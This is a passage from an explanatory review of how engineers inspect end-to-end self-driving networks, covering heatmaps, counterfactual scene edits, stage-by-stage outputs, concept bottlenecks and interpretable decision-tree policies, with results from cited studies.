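| Lane marking | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 15% | 0.12 |
| Shadow | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.20 |

The brake light ranks highest because it contributed most to the sum. A gradient map of the same unit would rank the shadow highest, because each input's gradient is its weight. Neither map is wrong, but an engineer who doesn't know which kind is on the screen can easily misread it.

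The rule can also become unstable when the sum is close to zero. If the shadow's weight were −2.8, its product would be −1.4 and the sum only 0.1, so the brake light would receive a relevance of 9.6 and the shadow −11.2. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator to prevent this.

Many networks contain attention layers, which give each region of the image a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combine the regions' data in those proportions. An attention map displays these weights, so it needs no extra calculation. A large weight does not prove that a region affected the output, because later layers may not use its data. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, warn that in planners with many components, attention may have little to do with the visual evidence behind a plan.

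### Early tests on steering networks

NVIDIA's researchers built a heatmap method called VisualBackProp for PilotNet, their 2016 steering network. The late layers of such a network contain the information most relevant to steering but have a coarse resolution, while the early layers are sharper. VisualBackProp combines the two and is fast enough to run in a moving car. In 2017, its heatmaps highlighted lane markings, other cars, and road edges formed by grass or parked vehicles.

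The researchers judged these heatmaps by eye, but Mohseni and colleagues (2019) tested them by training a second network to predict PilotNet's errors. According to Zablocki and colleagues, this network predicted the errors better from the heatmaps than from the raw camera images, especially in adverse conditions.

Kim and Canny, also in 2017, tested whether the highlighted regions mattered. Their steering model had an attention layer, whose maps highlighted separate patches of the camera image. They blanked out each patch, ran the model again and measured how much worse it steered. Blanking out about 60% of the patches made no real difference, so they removed those from the map. The rest lay on things that human drivers also look at, such as other cars and lane markings.

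A more recent approach changes the training so that the maps come out better, which means that the explained model is no longer the original one. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, started from TCP, a model that drives in the simulator CARLA using a single front camera. Such a model turns the image into a stack of feature maps, each a grid showing where one learned feature is active. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn added a term to the training error that rewards feature maps for being active in different places:

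$$L_{\text{div}}=-\sum_{\text{positions}}\max_{l}\ \hat s^{\,l}$$

where *ŝˡ* is the share of feature map *l*'s activity at a given position, scaled down if the map is weak overall. If two equally strong maps concentrate on the same spot, the sum of the maxima is 1 and the term is −1. If they concentrate on different spots, it is −2. Training lowers the error and so spreads the features out.

The new model drove better in closed-loop tests on 16 types of route:

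| | TCP | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score (route completed, reduced for violations) | 53.1 | 61.9 |
| Route completed | 88% | 98% |
| Red-light violations per km | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations per km | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The system scored 70.7 on CARLA's public leaderboard and ranked fourth of 31 entries, while the researchers' own reproduction of TCP scored 58.6. The researchers attributed the system's extra stop-sign violations to its speed, since TCP's hesitant driving happened to satisfy the simulator's stopping rule more often.

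It is less clear whether the model became more interpretable. In one simulated town, the heatmap covered 30% of the area of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights, up from 9%. But only about 2% of the heatmap itself fell on these objects, the same as before. Since the overlap tripled but stayed the same fraction of the heatmap, the heatmap must have grown too, and a bigger heatmap covers more of these objects by chance. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn reply that the objects fill only a small part of each picture and that the model also uses other features. They also say the new maps explain three times as much of the variation in one of the model's two steering outputs. But the correlations they report for that output are 0.12 for the new model and −0.22 for TCP, which means that TCP's maps explain more of the variation.

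They report that better interpretability goes together with fewer violations. But the same training term changed both, and richer features might have improved the driving even if nobody had looked at a heatmap.

### Changing the scene instead of colouring it

A heatmap can highlight a traffic light as important without showing whether the model responded to the red colour, the shape of the housing or the pole. A counterfactual image is more specific. It is a copy of the scene with the smallest realistic change that flips the model's decision. If turning the light green switches the decision from "stop" to "move forward", then the light's colour influenced the decision.

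To find such images, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, use a generator, a network that turns a compact code into a realistic street scene. They look for the code *z* that minimises

$$L_{\text{decision}}\big(M(G(z)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{dist}}(z,z_0)$$

where *G* is the generator, *M* the model they want to explain, *y* the opposite decision and *z₀* the code of the original scene. The first term shrinks as the model moves towards the opposite decision. The second keeps the new scene close to the old one, and λ sets the balance between them.

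The generator is essential because a search that could alter any pixel freely would usually end in an adversarial example, an image that flips the decision through changes too faint for a person to notice. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in what the changes mean to people. Using the generator to search among realistic scenes makes a visible change, such as a different light, more likely.

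Jacob and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that decides whether a car can move forward, and flipped its decision in more than 99.5% of cases. Many of the edits were reasonable, such as changes to traffic lights and to the brake lights of the car in front. When the researchers allowed changes to the traffic lights alone, a green light was enough to produce "move forward" even though a stopped car was blocking the way. Green or red gleams on the fronts of buildings could also flip the decision. An engineer can then collect recordings of coloured reflections and check how the classifier handles them.

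STEEX keeps every object in its place, so it cannot show whether an object's position matters. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this limit by representing a scene as up to 40 blobs, each with its own position, size and appearance. Its edits can move a parked car closer or add a vehicle. In one scene, the classifier ignored the car in front, whose brake lights seemed to be on, but switched to "stop" when another car's brake lights came on too.

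*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) makes the search more than 30 times faster than the method it builds on. At each step, it uses a kind of heatmap to limit changes to the tenth of the picture with the largest gradients. In the driving experiments, the three methods explain classifiers that choose between simple actions or, in one case, a network that marks drivable road, but none explains a planned trajectory.

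### Braking for the wrong reason

Developers want heatmaps and edited images mainly to catch models that get the right answer from the wrong cue. For example, the camera's view might include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the braking almost always coincide, so a model trained to imitate the driver can do well by braking whenever the light is on. When that model drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so the model may never brake. De Haan and colleagues (2019) call this causal confusion. A faithful heatmap would highlight the dashboard light, and a counterfactual image would show the same scene with the light off.

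Another shortcut uses the car's own past motion. A car travelling at a steady 10 metres per second will be 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. A planner that extends this motion without using any information about the road has a displacement error of zero whenever the human driver held the same speed. If the driver braked gently, at 1 metre per second squared, the error is about 2.3 metres. But if the driver brakes like this in only one recording in twenty and holds a steady speed in the rest, the average error is still below 0.12 metres. Li and colleagues (2024) raised this problem, asking in their paper's title whether the car's own status is all a planner needs in open-loop tests.

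A heatmap of the camera image is a poor way to detect this shortcut. The speed reading is not part of the image, and a heatmap scaled to its own brightest point will highlight something even if the planner hardly used the camera. To detect the shortcut, engineers have to estimate the influence of the speed reading as well, or change the scene and see whether the plan changes.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used edited images to test six published driving models, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. They took recorded scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two edited versions of each, one with the pedestrian removed and one darkened to resemble night. They then measured how far each edit moved the planned trajectory. A model that uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting should react much more to the removal. In all six models, removing the pedestrian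 moved the plan less than half as far as darkening the picture did.

The researchers also picked out 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of her. Her presence both shifted the plan by at least half a metre and increased its distance from her by at least half a metre in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Removing the pedestrian changed the models' displacement errors by at most 0.07 metres, so the usual open-loop score could hardly have shown whether a model had detected her.

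These results probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The car had been standing still in most of the recordings, so the researchers told the models that it was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second, which the camera images could contradict. SimLingo, one of the six, had trained only in a simulator. The tests were also open-loop and covered 2.5 seconds, so a model that would have braked later got no credit. Even so, 1.9% is very low, and *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports a similar weakness in vision-language models. The models' driving decisions changed about as much when researchers masked an irrelevant object as when they masked a relevant one, whereas people changed their decisions only when the masked object was relevant.

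### Are the explanations faithful?

The best-known objection to heatmaps comes from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who replaced networks' trained weights with random numbers. This destroys everything a network has learned, so a map that reflects what it learned should change completely, but with some methods the map barely changed. According to Zablocki and colleagues, these methods behaved like edge detectors, tracing outlines in the image regardless of how the network used them.

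This matters especially for driving, because lane markings, kerbs and cars have some of the sharpest edges in a road scene. A method that only traced edges would highlight just what a good driver looks at, and the engineer would conclude that the network was working properly. Judging the 2017 PilotNet maps by eye therefore provides weaker evidence than it seems to. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) raised a further problem by altering images so that the heatmap no longer highlighted the important regions, although the network's answer stayed the same.

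Defenders of heatmaps can reply that only some methods fail the randomisation check, and that anyone can run it before trusting a map. Passing the check shows only that the map depends on the weights, so researchers also test whether the highlighted regions affect the model's output, much as Kim and Canny did. Yang, Liu and colleagues build this test into their method, which looks for regions that are enough to produce nearly the same trajectory when the rest of the image is hidden, and whose removal changes the trajectory a great deal. They tested it on the UniAD planner by removing regions in order of importance and measuring how much of the original plan remained. Their method scored 0.15, against 0.34 for one that masks regions at random (lower is better).

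When part of an image is hidden, the network may react to the blank patch itself, because it wasn't trained on roads with blank patches. Hooker and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by hiding the highlighted pixels in the training images too and retraining the network. If the pixels mattered, the retrained network should perform badly, though this tests a different network from the one in the car.

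Counterfactual methods run the actual model on the edited image, so they show with certainty that the edited scene flips the decision. It is less certain which part of the edit was responsible. *SparseWAM* (2026) warns that automatic edits can fail silently, for instance by leaving a removed vehicle partly visible or altering other road users, though human reviewers rejected only 1.82% of its edits. Adding objects is harder than removing them. In *TrafficImag* (2026), the image editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of vehicle removals but only 76.7% of insertions. Such errors also affect other work that uses edited images, such as the tests of single internal features in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026). Even perfect edits may not show why the model made a decision, because several counterfactual images can explain the same decision and contradict each other.

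### Do they cover enough, and do they help?

Heatmaps and edited images are weakest in coverage, because each picture explains only one decision. Careful heatmaps are also slow to make. The method of Yang, Liu and colleagues took nearly three minutes per sample on the fastest of three planners and 21 minutes on UniAD. At two samples per second, an hour of driving would produce 7,200 heatmaps, more than an engineer would want to review, and making them would take about two weeks on the fastest planner.

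Yang, Liu and colleagues reduced each heatmap to three numbers, which describe how concentrated the colour is in the whole image, within each camera view and across the six cameras. Plans that depended heavily on a few small regions tended to be riskier. Given one plan that led to a collision with a recorded obstacle and one that did not, the researchers could use the three numbers to pick out the plan that led to the collision 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing and between 55% and 64% using simple counts and positions of the visible objects. The tenth of plans they flagged as most suspicious included about 40% of the tenth with the largest displacement errors.

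This signal is real but hard to use. For recorded drives, engineers can calculate the displacement error directly, without heatmaps. On the road, where nobody knows the error in advance, the method is far too slow to warn of a bad plan. It also doesn't show why a plan is bad.

Zemni and colleagues tested whether counterfactual images help people find a flaw in a classifier. They trained the classifier to decide whether a car could turn right, and deliberately made it flawed so that cars on the left could also influence the decision. Twenty people saw example scenes with the classifier's decisions and counterfactual images, and another 20 saw only the scenes and decisions. Everyone then predicted the classifier's decisions on new scenes and described what they had understood. Those who had seen counterfactuals predicted 70% of the decisions correctly, compared with 52.5% in the other group.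 The left side was mentioned by 65% of those who had seen counterfactuals and by nobody in the other group.

That is good evidence of usability, and much better evidence than a heatmap that looks right to its makers. But the comparison group had no explanation, so the experiment does not show that counterfactual images work better than heatmaps. The classifier also made a single yes-or-no decision, and its flaw was simple enough to identify in one word. Even so, seven of the 20 people who saw the counterfactual images missed it.

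## Does splitting a network into stages make it easier to inspect?

Most heatmaps and edited images explain a network as it is. Some designers instead change the network so that, before producing a trajectory, it produces outputs that people understand, such as a list of detected objects, a lane map or a forecast of other cars' movements. Engineers can then check each stage's output, as in a modular pipeline, while back-propagation still trains all the stages together to improve the trajectory.

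Splitting a network into stages makes faults easier to trace only if the network uses the quantities displayed for each stage to compute its trajectory, and many designs don't require it to.

### One scene, stage by stage

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes UniAD, the network that made this design popular among researchers. UniAD first combines the camera images into a bird's-eye-view map, a grid seen from above in which each cell holds a list of numbers with no obvious meaning. All of the network's stages use this map.

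Suppose a lorry is pulling out of a side street, and the network plans a path that would hit it. An engineer could check five outputs:

| Stage | Output | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | A box for each road user, followed from frame to frame | Is the lorry there, in the right place and as one vehicle? |
| Mapping | Lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable area | Does the side street join the road where it should? |
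| Motion forecasting | Several possible paths for each road user | Does the lorry enter the car's lane in any of them? |
| Occupancy prediction | The grid cells that road users will fill at each coming moment | Are the cells ahead of the car occupied, and early enough? |
| Planning | The car's own future positions | Does the path cross occupied cells? |

She would look for the first wrong output, as in a modular pipeline. Tracking is a likely place to start, since Hu, Yang and colleagues report that UniAD fails mainly in rare situations, such as scenes with large trucks and trailers. The stages produce outputs for every frame, so these outputs cover far more driving than a few heatmaps could.

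However, the stages pass each other *queries* rather than the boxes and paths that the engineer sees. Queries are lists of numbers from which small sub-networks called heads produce those readable outputs. The planner combines the query for its own car with a navigation command (left, right or straight on) and data taken directly from the bird's-eye-view map, so it can respond to a lorry that the tracking stage missed. Hu, Yang and colleagues found a case in which the plan stayed reasonable although the tracking stage had missed objects or got their headings badly wrong. They present this as a strength, which it is for a passenger, but it also means that an engineer can't assume that a mistake in the object list caused a bad plan, or that the planner used the list when it was correct.

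The occupancy grid has a more definite role. Once the planner has produced a path τ̂, a separate calculation replaces it with the path τ that minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{coord}}\lVert \tau-\hat\tau\rVert+\lambda_{\text{obs}}\sum_t D(\tau_t,\hat O^t)$$

The first term keeps the new path close to the original. In the second term, *D* grows as the car's position at time *t* gets nearer to the cells *Ôᵗ* that the network expects to be occupied. The two λ values set the relative weight of the terms. An engineer can see exactly which cells shifted the path and by how much, but not why the planner proposed the original path.

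### Choosing a path by its cost

An earlier network gave readable outputs more influence over the choice of path. As Hu, Chen and colleagues explain in *ST-P3*, their planner generates many paths that the car could physically follow and picks the one with the lowest cost:

$$f(\tau)=f_o(\tau,o,m)+f_v(\tau)+f_r(\tau)$$

Here *f_o* is a safety cost based on the predicted occupancy *o* and the lane map *m*. The term *f_r* penalises jerky or sharply curved paths and rewards progress. The term *f_v* comes from a cost map that the network learned in training, because nobody could list every consideration by hand.

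With invented numbers, three paths might compare like this:

| Path | Safety | Learned cost | Comfort and progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Swerve | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the planner brakes because the safety cost ruled out carrying on, an engineer can tell. If the learned cost decided it, she can tell only that the network gave some places a high cost. Hu, Chen and colleagues cap the learned cost so that it can't dominate. Later planners such as GTRS also score candidate paths, using separate heads.

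The costs don't include traffic lights. ST-P3 handles these by passing the chosen path through another small network, which adjusts it using features from the front camera. When the car stops at a red light, the reason may therefore not appear in the cost table. On recorded drives, the collision rate was 0.85% with the choice by cost alone and 1.09% with the adjusting network alone. Using both gave the lowest rate, 0.51%, so the best result depended partly on a step that the costs don't explain.

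### Do intermediate outputs improve the plan?

Researchers test what each part of a network contributes by removing it and comparing the results, which they call an ablation. Hu, Yang and colleagues did this for UniAD in open-loop tests:

| Version | Displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All tasks, as separate heads | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Tracking, mapping and forecasts connected to planning | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
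| The same, with occupancy | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

Adding readable heads without connecting them made the plans slightly worse, while connecting them helped, and occupancy reduced collisions most.

Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, mainly at NVIDIA, reached a different conclusion in *PARA-Drive* (2024). They first corrected the scoring. The usual method ignored which way the car was pointing and used half-metre cells, so even the human drivers' recorded paths "collided" 0.38% of the time. It also left out pedestrians. When they then removed two of UniAD's connections, the one from the map to the forecasts and the occupancy adjustment, the collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.13%. They found that the occupancy adjustment often produced zigzag paths when several objects were nearby. Some of the disagreement about occupancy may come from the change in scoring.

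In their most informative experiment, they cut the planner off from the bird's-eye-view map and gave it the output of a single stage, either in readable form or as queries. The collision rates were:

| Only information about the scene | Readable output | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Motion forecasting | 0.97% | 0.14% |
| Mapping | 1.22% | 0.20% |
| Occupancy prediction | 1.85% | 0.38% |

Planners that had to rely on the readable output collided about five to seven times as often. This gives a rough estimate of how much worse a planner does when it can use only what an engineer can see. A planner given boxes, lanes and occupancy together would presumably do better than any of these planners.

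PARA-Drive, the network they built from these findings, runs all the tasks side by side from the same bird's-eye-view map, and its planner uses none of their outputs. The planner still needs the other tasks during training. Removing the occupancy task raised the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64%, and removing mapping raised the share of planned positions in the wrong lane from 1.2% to 3.0%. Once the network is in the car, an operator can switch off the mapping, forecasting and occupancy heads to save time without changing the planned path. Weng and colleagues suggest running them only when needed for interpretability, safety checks or a display. A lane map shown on such a display may be accurate, but the planner didn't use it to choose the path.

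These results come from recorded drives, and *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) points out that nobody had adequately tested such designs in a closed loop. The results also call for caution because, according to *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open Loop End to End* (2024), a planner that received only its own car's motion matched the best networks on the usual open-loop scores. Weng and colleagues dealt with this partly by scoring turns and other manoeuvres separately. In those manoeuvres, a planner of that kind collided 0.94% of the time, compared with 0.14% for PARA-Drive.

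### What recent planners kept

Since PARA-Drive, many designers have kept some perception tasks but abandoned the fixed order of stages. In *DriveTransformer*, Jia, You and colleagues (2025) blame that order for accumulating errors and unstable training, and let the tasks exchange information directly. *Perception in Plan* (2025) partly reverses the order, so candidate paths determine which parts of the scene the network examines at each step. This may suit driving, but engineers can no longer treat perception as finished before planning begins, which makes it harder to tell which stage failed first.

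Others dropped the stages to save labour, because people have to label every object in three dimensions before a network can learn to detect them. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports that a planner trained without these labels had a collision rate of 0.43% at three seconds, compared with 0.71% for UniAD. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) starts from PARA-Drive and keeps an object detector to train the bird's-eye-view map, but removes the tasks it describes as non-essential. In contrast, *UniTeD* (2026) generates detections and plans together and reports that each improves the other.

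Better vision models may be making the extra perception tasks less useful for driving. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports that these tasks raised the score of a planner called TransFuser from 82.6 to 83.6. When TransFuser was also trained to match the internal features of large, pretrained vision models, the best of those models gave a score of 89.3 with the perception tasks and 89.1 without them. The tasks made a substantial difference only with less suitable vision models, where the lowest score was 88.8 with them and 86.4 without. In *S2Planner* (2026), adding a perception head lowered the score, though the comparison was not controlled. If this pattern holds, inspection will be the main reason to keep readable outputs, and developers will have to decide whether it justifies the labels and computing time.

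### Making the decision depend on named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* removes the planner's other sources of information. The network makes its prediction in two steps:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The first part, *g*, turns the camera image *x* into a list ĉ of values for concepts that people have named. The second, *f*, computes the decision ŷ using only those values. For example, *g* might output 0.9 for "pedestrian near the kerb", 0.1 for "brake lights ahead" and 0.8 for "wet road". If *f* multiplies these by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 and adds the results, the braking command is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.67. The engineer can see that the pedestrian accounts for most of the command, which would be 0.22 if the pedestrian value were 0.

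*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) applies this idea to sequences of driving images. Its model predicts control commands about as well as ordinary opaque models, and the concepts help explain changes such as a growing distance to the car in front. But the second step uses a Longformer, a network designed for long sequences, which is more complicated than a weighted sum. An engineer can therefore read the concepts but can't follow how they lead to a command.

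Even a simple second step can mislead through *leakage*, in which concept values contain information about things other than the named concept. Suppose "wet road" is not on the list of concepts, but wet roads matter for braking. If developers train both steps together, *g* may learn to output 0.91 for a pedestrian on a wet road and 0.97 for one on a dry road. The engineer sees a pedestrian in both cases, while *f* uses the difference to brake earlier on the wet road. If she corrects 0.91 to 1.00 to test the system, she also unknowingly removes the information that the road is wet.

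Developers can reduce leakage by training *g* on the concept labels first and then holding it fixed, or by rounding each value to 0 or 1. Rounding removes the decimals that can carry leaked information, but it also discards real uncertainty, so a half-hidden child with a value of 0.45 is recorded as absent.

UniAD's queries have the same problem on a larger scale, because they can contain information that their heads don't output. In the PARA-Drive experiment, the planner worked almost normally with only the forecasting queries, but not with the boxes. The queries must have contained information that the boxes lacked, probably including the shape of the road. An engineer who treats a box as a summary of its query therefore misses much of what the planner received.

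Concepts could also help with the safety case. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, propose assigning named concepts to a network's internal activity, so that engineers can divide the network at that point and verify its parts separately. An earlier outline, *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case*, adds that engineers could then write requirements in terms of the concepts. One might be that the car must brake whenever the value for "pedestrian in path" exceeds 0.5. If the second part depends only on concepts, a mathematical proof could cover every possible combination of their values, and leakage would not invalidate it. But the proof would not help if the first part output 0.1 for a real pedestrian, and that part still has no complete specification. Schwalbe and Schels demonstrated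 the required analysis only on a minimal example.

### Does the planner use what it displays?

Most driving networks have no strict bottleneck, so engineers have to find out by experiment which intermediate outputs affect the driving. The obvious way is to change one and see whether the car drives differently.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried this at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Their planner received a bird's-eye-view map computed from cameras and laser sensors, along with readable information such as lists of obstacles and traffic lights. To keep perception errors out of the experiment, they took the readable information straight from the simulator. They then set one input at a time to zero and measured the closed-loop driving score:

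| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.3 |
| Obstacle list | 94.9 |
| Stop signs | 94.9 |
| Lane map | 94.6 |
| Bird's-eye-view map | 51.7 |
| Traffic lights | 49.7 |

The planner drove just as well without a perfect list of obstacles, presumably because the bird's-eye-view map contained the same information in a form people can't read. But when the researchers changed a green light to red in the planner's input, the car braked before the stop line. An engineer investigating a missed red light would therefore do well to start with the traffic-light input, but she would learn little about a collision from a flawless obstacle list.

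But an unchanged score doesn't prove that an input had no effect. The researchers had randomly hidden inputs during training, which teaches a planner to cope without them. They also found that the plan became more sensitive to the obstacle list when something was in the way. The planner may have used the list when it was available and still scored as well without it.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, tested individual road users instead of whole inputs. They removed each detected road user from the data that a planner called SparseDrive uses for planning, and measured how far the plan moved. Then they compared this influence with a physical estimate of whether the road user could matter at all, based on its path, speed and type. Leaving out a correction for weather and lighting, the score for suspicious influence is

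$$\text{suspicion}=\text{influence}\times(1-\text{physical relevance})$$

To validate the score, they wrote an artificial planner that braked for mailboxes. The mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and a relevance of 0.06, which gives a suspicion of 0.79. Vehicles in or entering the car's path had an influence of 0.76 but a relevance of 0.78, which gives a suspicion of only 0.17. Their influence was too close to that of the mailboxes for influence alone to separate the two. Across 400 invented scenes, the method found 89% of the false causes of this kind, and 95% of the objects it flagged were such causes.

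In 81 frames of real driving, relevant road users influenced SparseDrive's plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average. So the planner uses its detections, and mostly the relevant ones. In some frames, though, an object well off the road moved the plan as much as a real hazard did. Removing such objects changed the displacement error, the usual score, by less than 0.1 metres, so these cases would not have shown up in that score.

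Engineers can use this diagnosis because it identifies a particular object to look for in the training data. But the estimate of physical relevance relies on the planner's own detections, so it will be wrong if the box is in the wrong place, and nobody can remove an object that the network never detected. The experiment also removes a road user's whole query, so it cannot show whether the planner responded to the position and speed in the box or to something else in the query.

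Designers can also make a readable output affect the driving by writing a rule that acts on it. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes a separate model that lists facts about the scene, such as the state of a traffic light, and a check that removes or shortens any planned path that conflicts with them. An engineer can trace each intervention to a listed fact, but whether the check improves the driving depends on where and how designers apply it.

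### Where the companies stand

In 2023, Hu, Yang and colleagues listed products from Mobileye, Tesla and NVIDIA as examples of networks with shared early layers and separate heads for different tasks. Companies have since moved closer to end-to-end models, but they differ on what engineers should still be able to see. Tesla and the British company Wayve both build end-to-end models. According to Li, Li and colleagues, Wayve has developed a language model called LINGO to make its models' decisions more transparent. NVIDIA's PARA-Drive researchers treated object and map outputs as optional, and the company's Alpamayo models produce text instead.

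Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls a system of many specialised modules "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale, but it also warns that pure end-to-end models risk "black box failures". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise. The parts of Waymo's model exchange learned features and train together, and the model also produces objects, their attributes and a map of the road. A separate layer in the car checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors introduce risks by relying on single end-to-end systems.

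Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, and its posts contain no ablation showing how much the readable outputs contribute. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* plays down the contrast because both companies train their driving models end to end.

Still, Waymo's use of objects and maps for checking avoids the main weakness of side outputs. A checker can use accurate outputs to reject a bad plan even if they don't reflect how the planner chose it. A complete conventional pipeline running alongside the learned model could also check plans, and engineers could read why it rejected one. Either arrangement can fail if the planner and the checker share a mistake. For example, if both depend on features in which a lorry is missing, the checker will approve a path through it. Waymo describes its checking layer as independent, but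 also as AI-based, so engineers may have a second opaque system to analyse when it fails.

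## Can the driving policy itself be readable?

Even when a car's screen shows every object and lane that the software has detected, nobody may be able to follow how the software chooses its path. Some researchers therefore try to make the policy readable. The policy is the part of the software that turns a description of the situation into an action, such as a steering angle or a trajectory. Anyone can read a policy that brakes when the time to collision falls below 2 seconds. City driving needs a much more complex policy, and researchers have tried to build readable ones with decision trees, very small networks, searches over possible manoeuvres and ordinary program code.

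### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The best-known argument for readable policies comes from outside driving research. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when mistakes have serious consequences, people should design interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. If an explanation matched its model in every case, it could replace the model; otherwise it is wrong in some cases, usually with no sign of which. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and a co-author go further and doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and they complain that most people never try to build an interpretable model.

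Camera images make it hard to build a readable driving policy. A model that advises a judge or a doctor can start from meaningful inputs, such as a person's age. A colour image of 1,600 by 900 pixels consists of 4.3 million brightness values, and a rule like "brake if pixel 812,000 is darker than 0.3" would be readable but useless, because that pixel may show a lorry now and the sky a second later. Rudin does count computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes. But people who build readable driving policies nearly always take their inputs from a separate perception network or from a simulator that supplies exact positions and speeds. They have tested whether the planning, which resembles the second half of a concept bottleneck, can be readable.

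### Decision trees trained by gradient descent

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the gap below 20 metres?" Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the action. Such tests are hard to train by back-propagation because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the answer unchanged and occasionally flips it, so there is no useful gradient.

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, start from a soft test, which gives a probability:

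$$y_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(w_i\cdot x-b_i)}}$$

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *wᵢ* holds the weights of test *i*, *bᵢ* is its threshold, α sets how sharply the answer changes near the threshold, and *yᵢ* is the probability of "yes". A soft test is hard to read because it mixes all the inputs. To harden it, the program keeps only the input *k* with the largest weight and replaces the probability with "yes" if α(*wᵢᵏxᵏ* − *bᵢ*) is above zero and "no" otherwise.

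Suppose a test uses the closing speed (weight 1) and the distance from the lane centre (weight 0.6), with a threshold of 3 and α equal to 1. At a closing speed of 2.8 metres per second and half a metre off centre, the sum is 2.8 + 0.3 − 3 = 0.1, so the probability of "yes" is 0.52. The hardened test compares only the closing speed with 3, so the answer is "no".

Earlier methods trained a soft decision tree and then converted its tests to hard yes-or-no ones. When Paleja and colleagues did this to a soft tree that scored 465 at lane keeping, its score fell to −43,526. Their own method uses hard tests throughout training and uses the soft version's gradients only for back-propagation, so engineers can read the same tree that produced the score. Each leaf holds a short formula, such as steering = 0.4 × heading error + 0.1.

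They trained the trees by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions in a simulator and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The table compares trees that use two inputs per leaf formula with ordinary neural networks on four simulated driving tasks. Parameter counts are in brackets.

| Task | Tree | Largest network | Better of two smaller networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 458.5 (125) | 478.2 (69,377) | 474.7 (127) |
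| Smoothing traffic on a one-lane ring | 121.9 (125) | 121.7 (77,569) | 121.8 (151) |
| The same with several lanes | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,011.9 (83,458) | 1,239.5 (3,266) |
| Figure-of-eight road | 1,088.6 (125) | 1,104.3 (73,473) | 1,077.7 (1,021) |

The trees perform about as well as neural networks, and each has only 16 leaves, so a person can follow any decision through four tests. The main claims are somewhat overstated, though. Paleja and colleagues report that their trees beat neural networks by up to 33%, but that figure comes from the ring with several lanes, where they average three networks, two of which gave very erratic results. The tree beat the best of the three by 3%. They also report 300 to 600 times fewer parameters, which is true only in comparison with the largest networks. At keeping in lane, a neural network with 127 parameters beat the tree with 125, so the task was small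 enough for a small model of either kind. Its input was 12 numbers describing the car and the lane, while the other tasks supplied the positions and speeds of all vehicles.

Paleja and colleagues expect harder environments to need larger trees, which end users would find difficult to interpret. A later paper, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), adds two simulated American motorways and user ratings that favour the trees. In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) have each leaf output the next several actions, so that a person can see a short plan. This makes the leaves longer, so a second procedure compensates by pruning branches during training. The best trees matched neural networks in three of four simulated tasks with up to 80% fewer parameters, but they began as copies of an already trained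 policy. In one version, only the first action controls the vehicle and the rest are forecasts of what the tree will do next, so the displayed plan may turn out wrong even though every test in the tree is readable.

### Nineteen neurons and a camera

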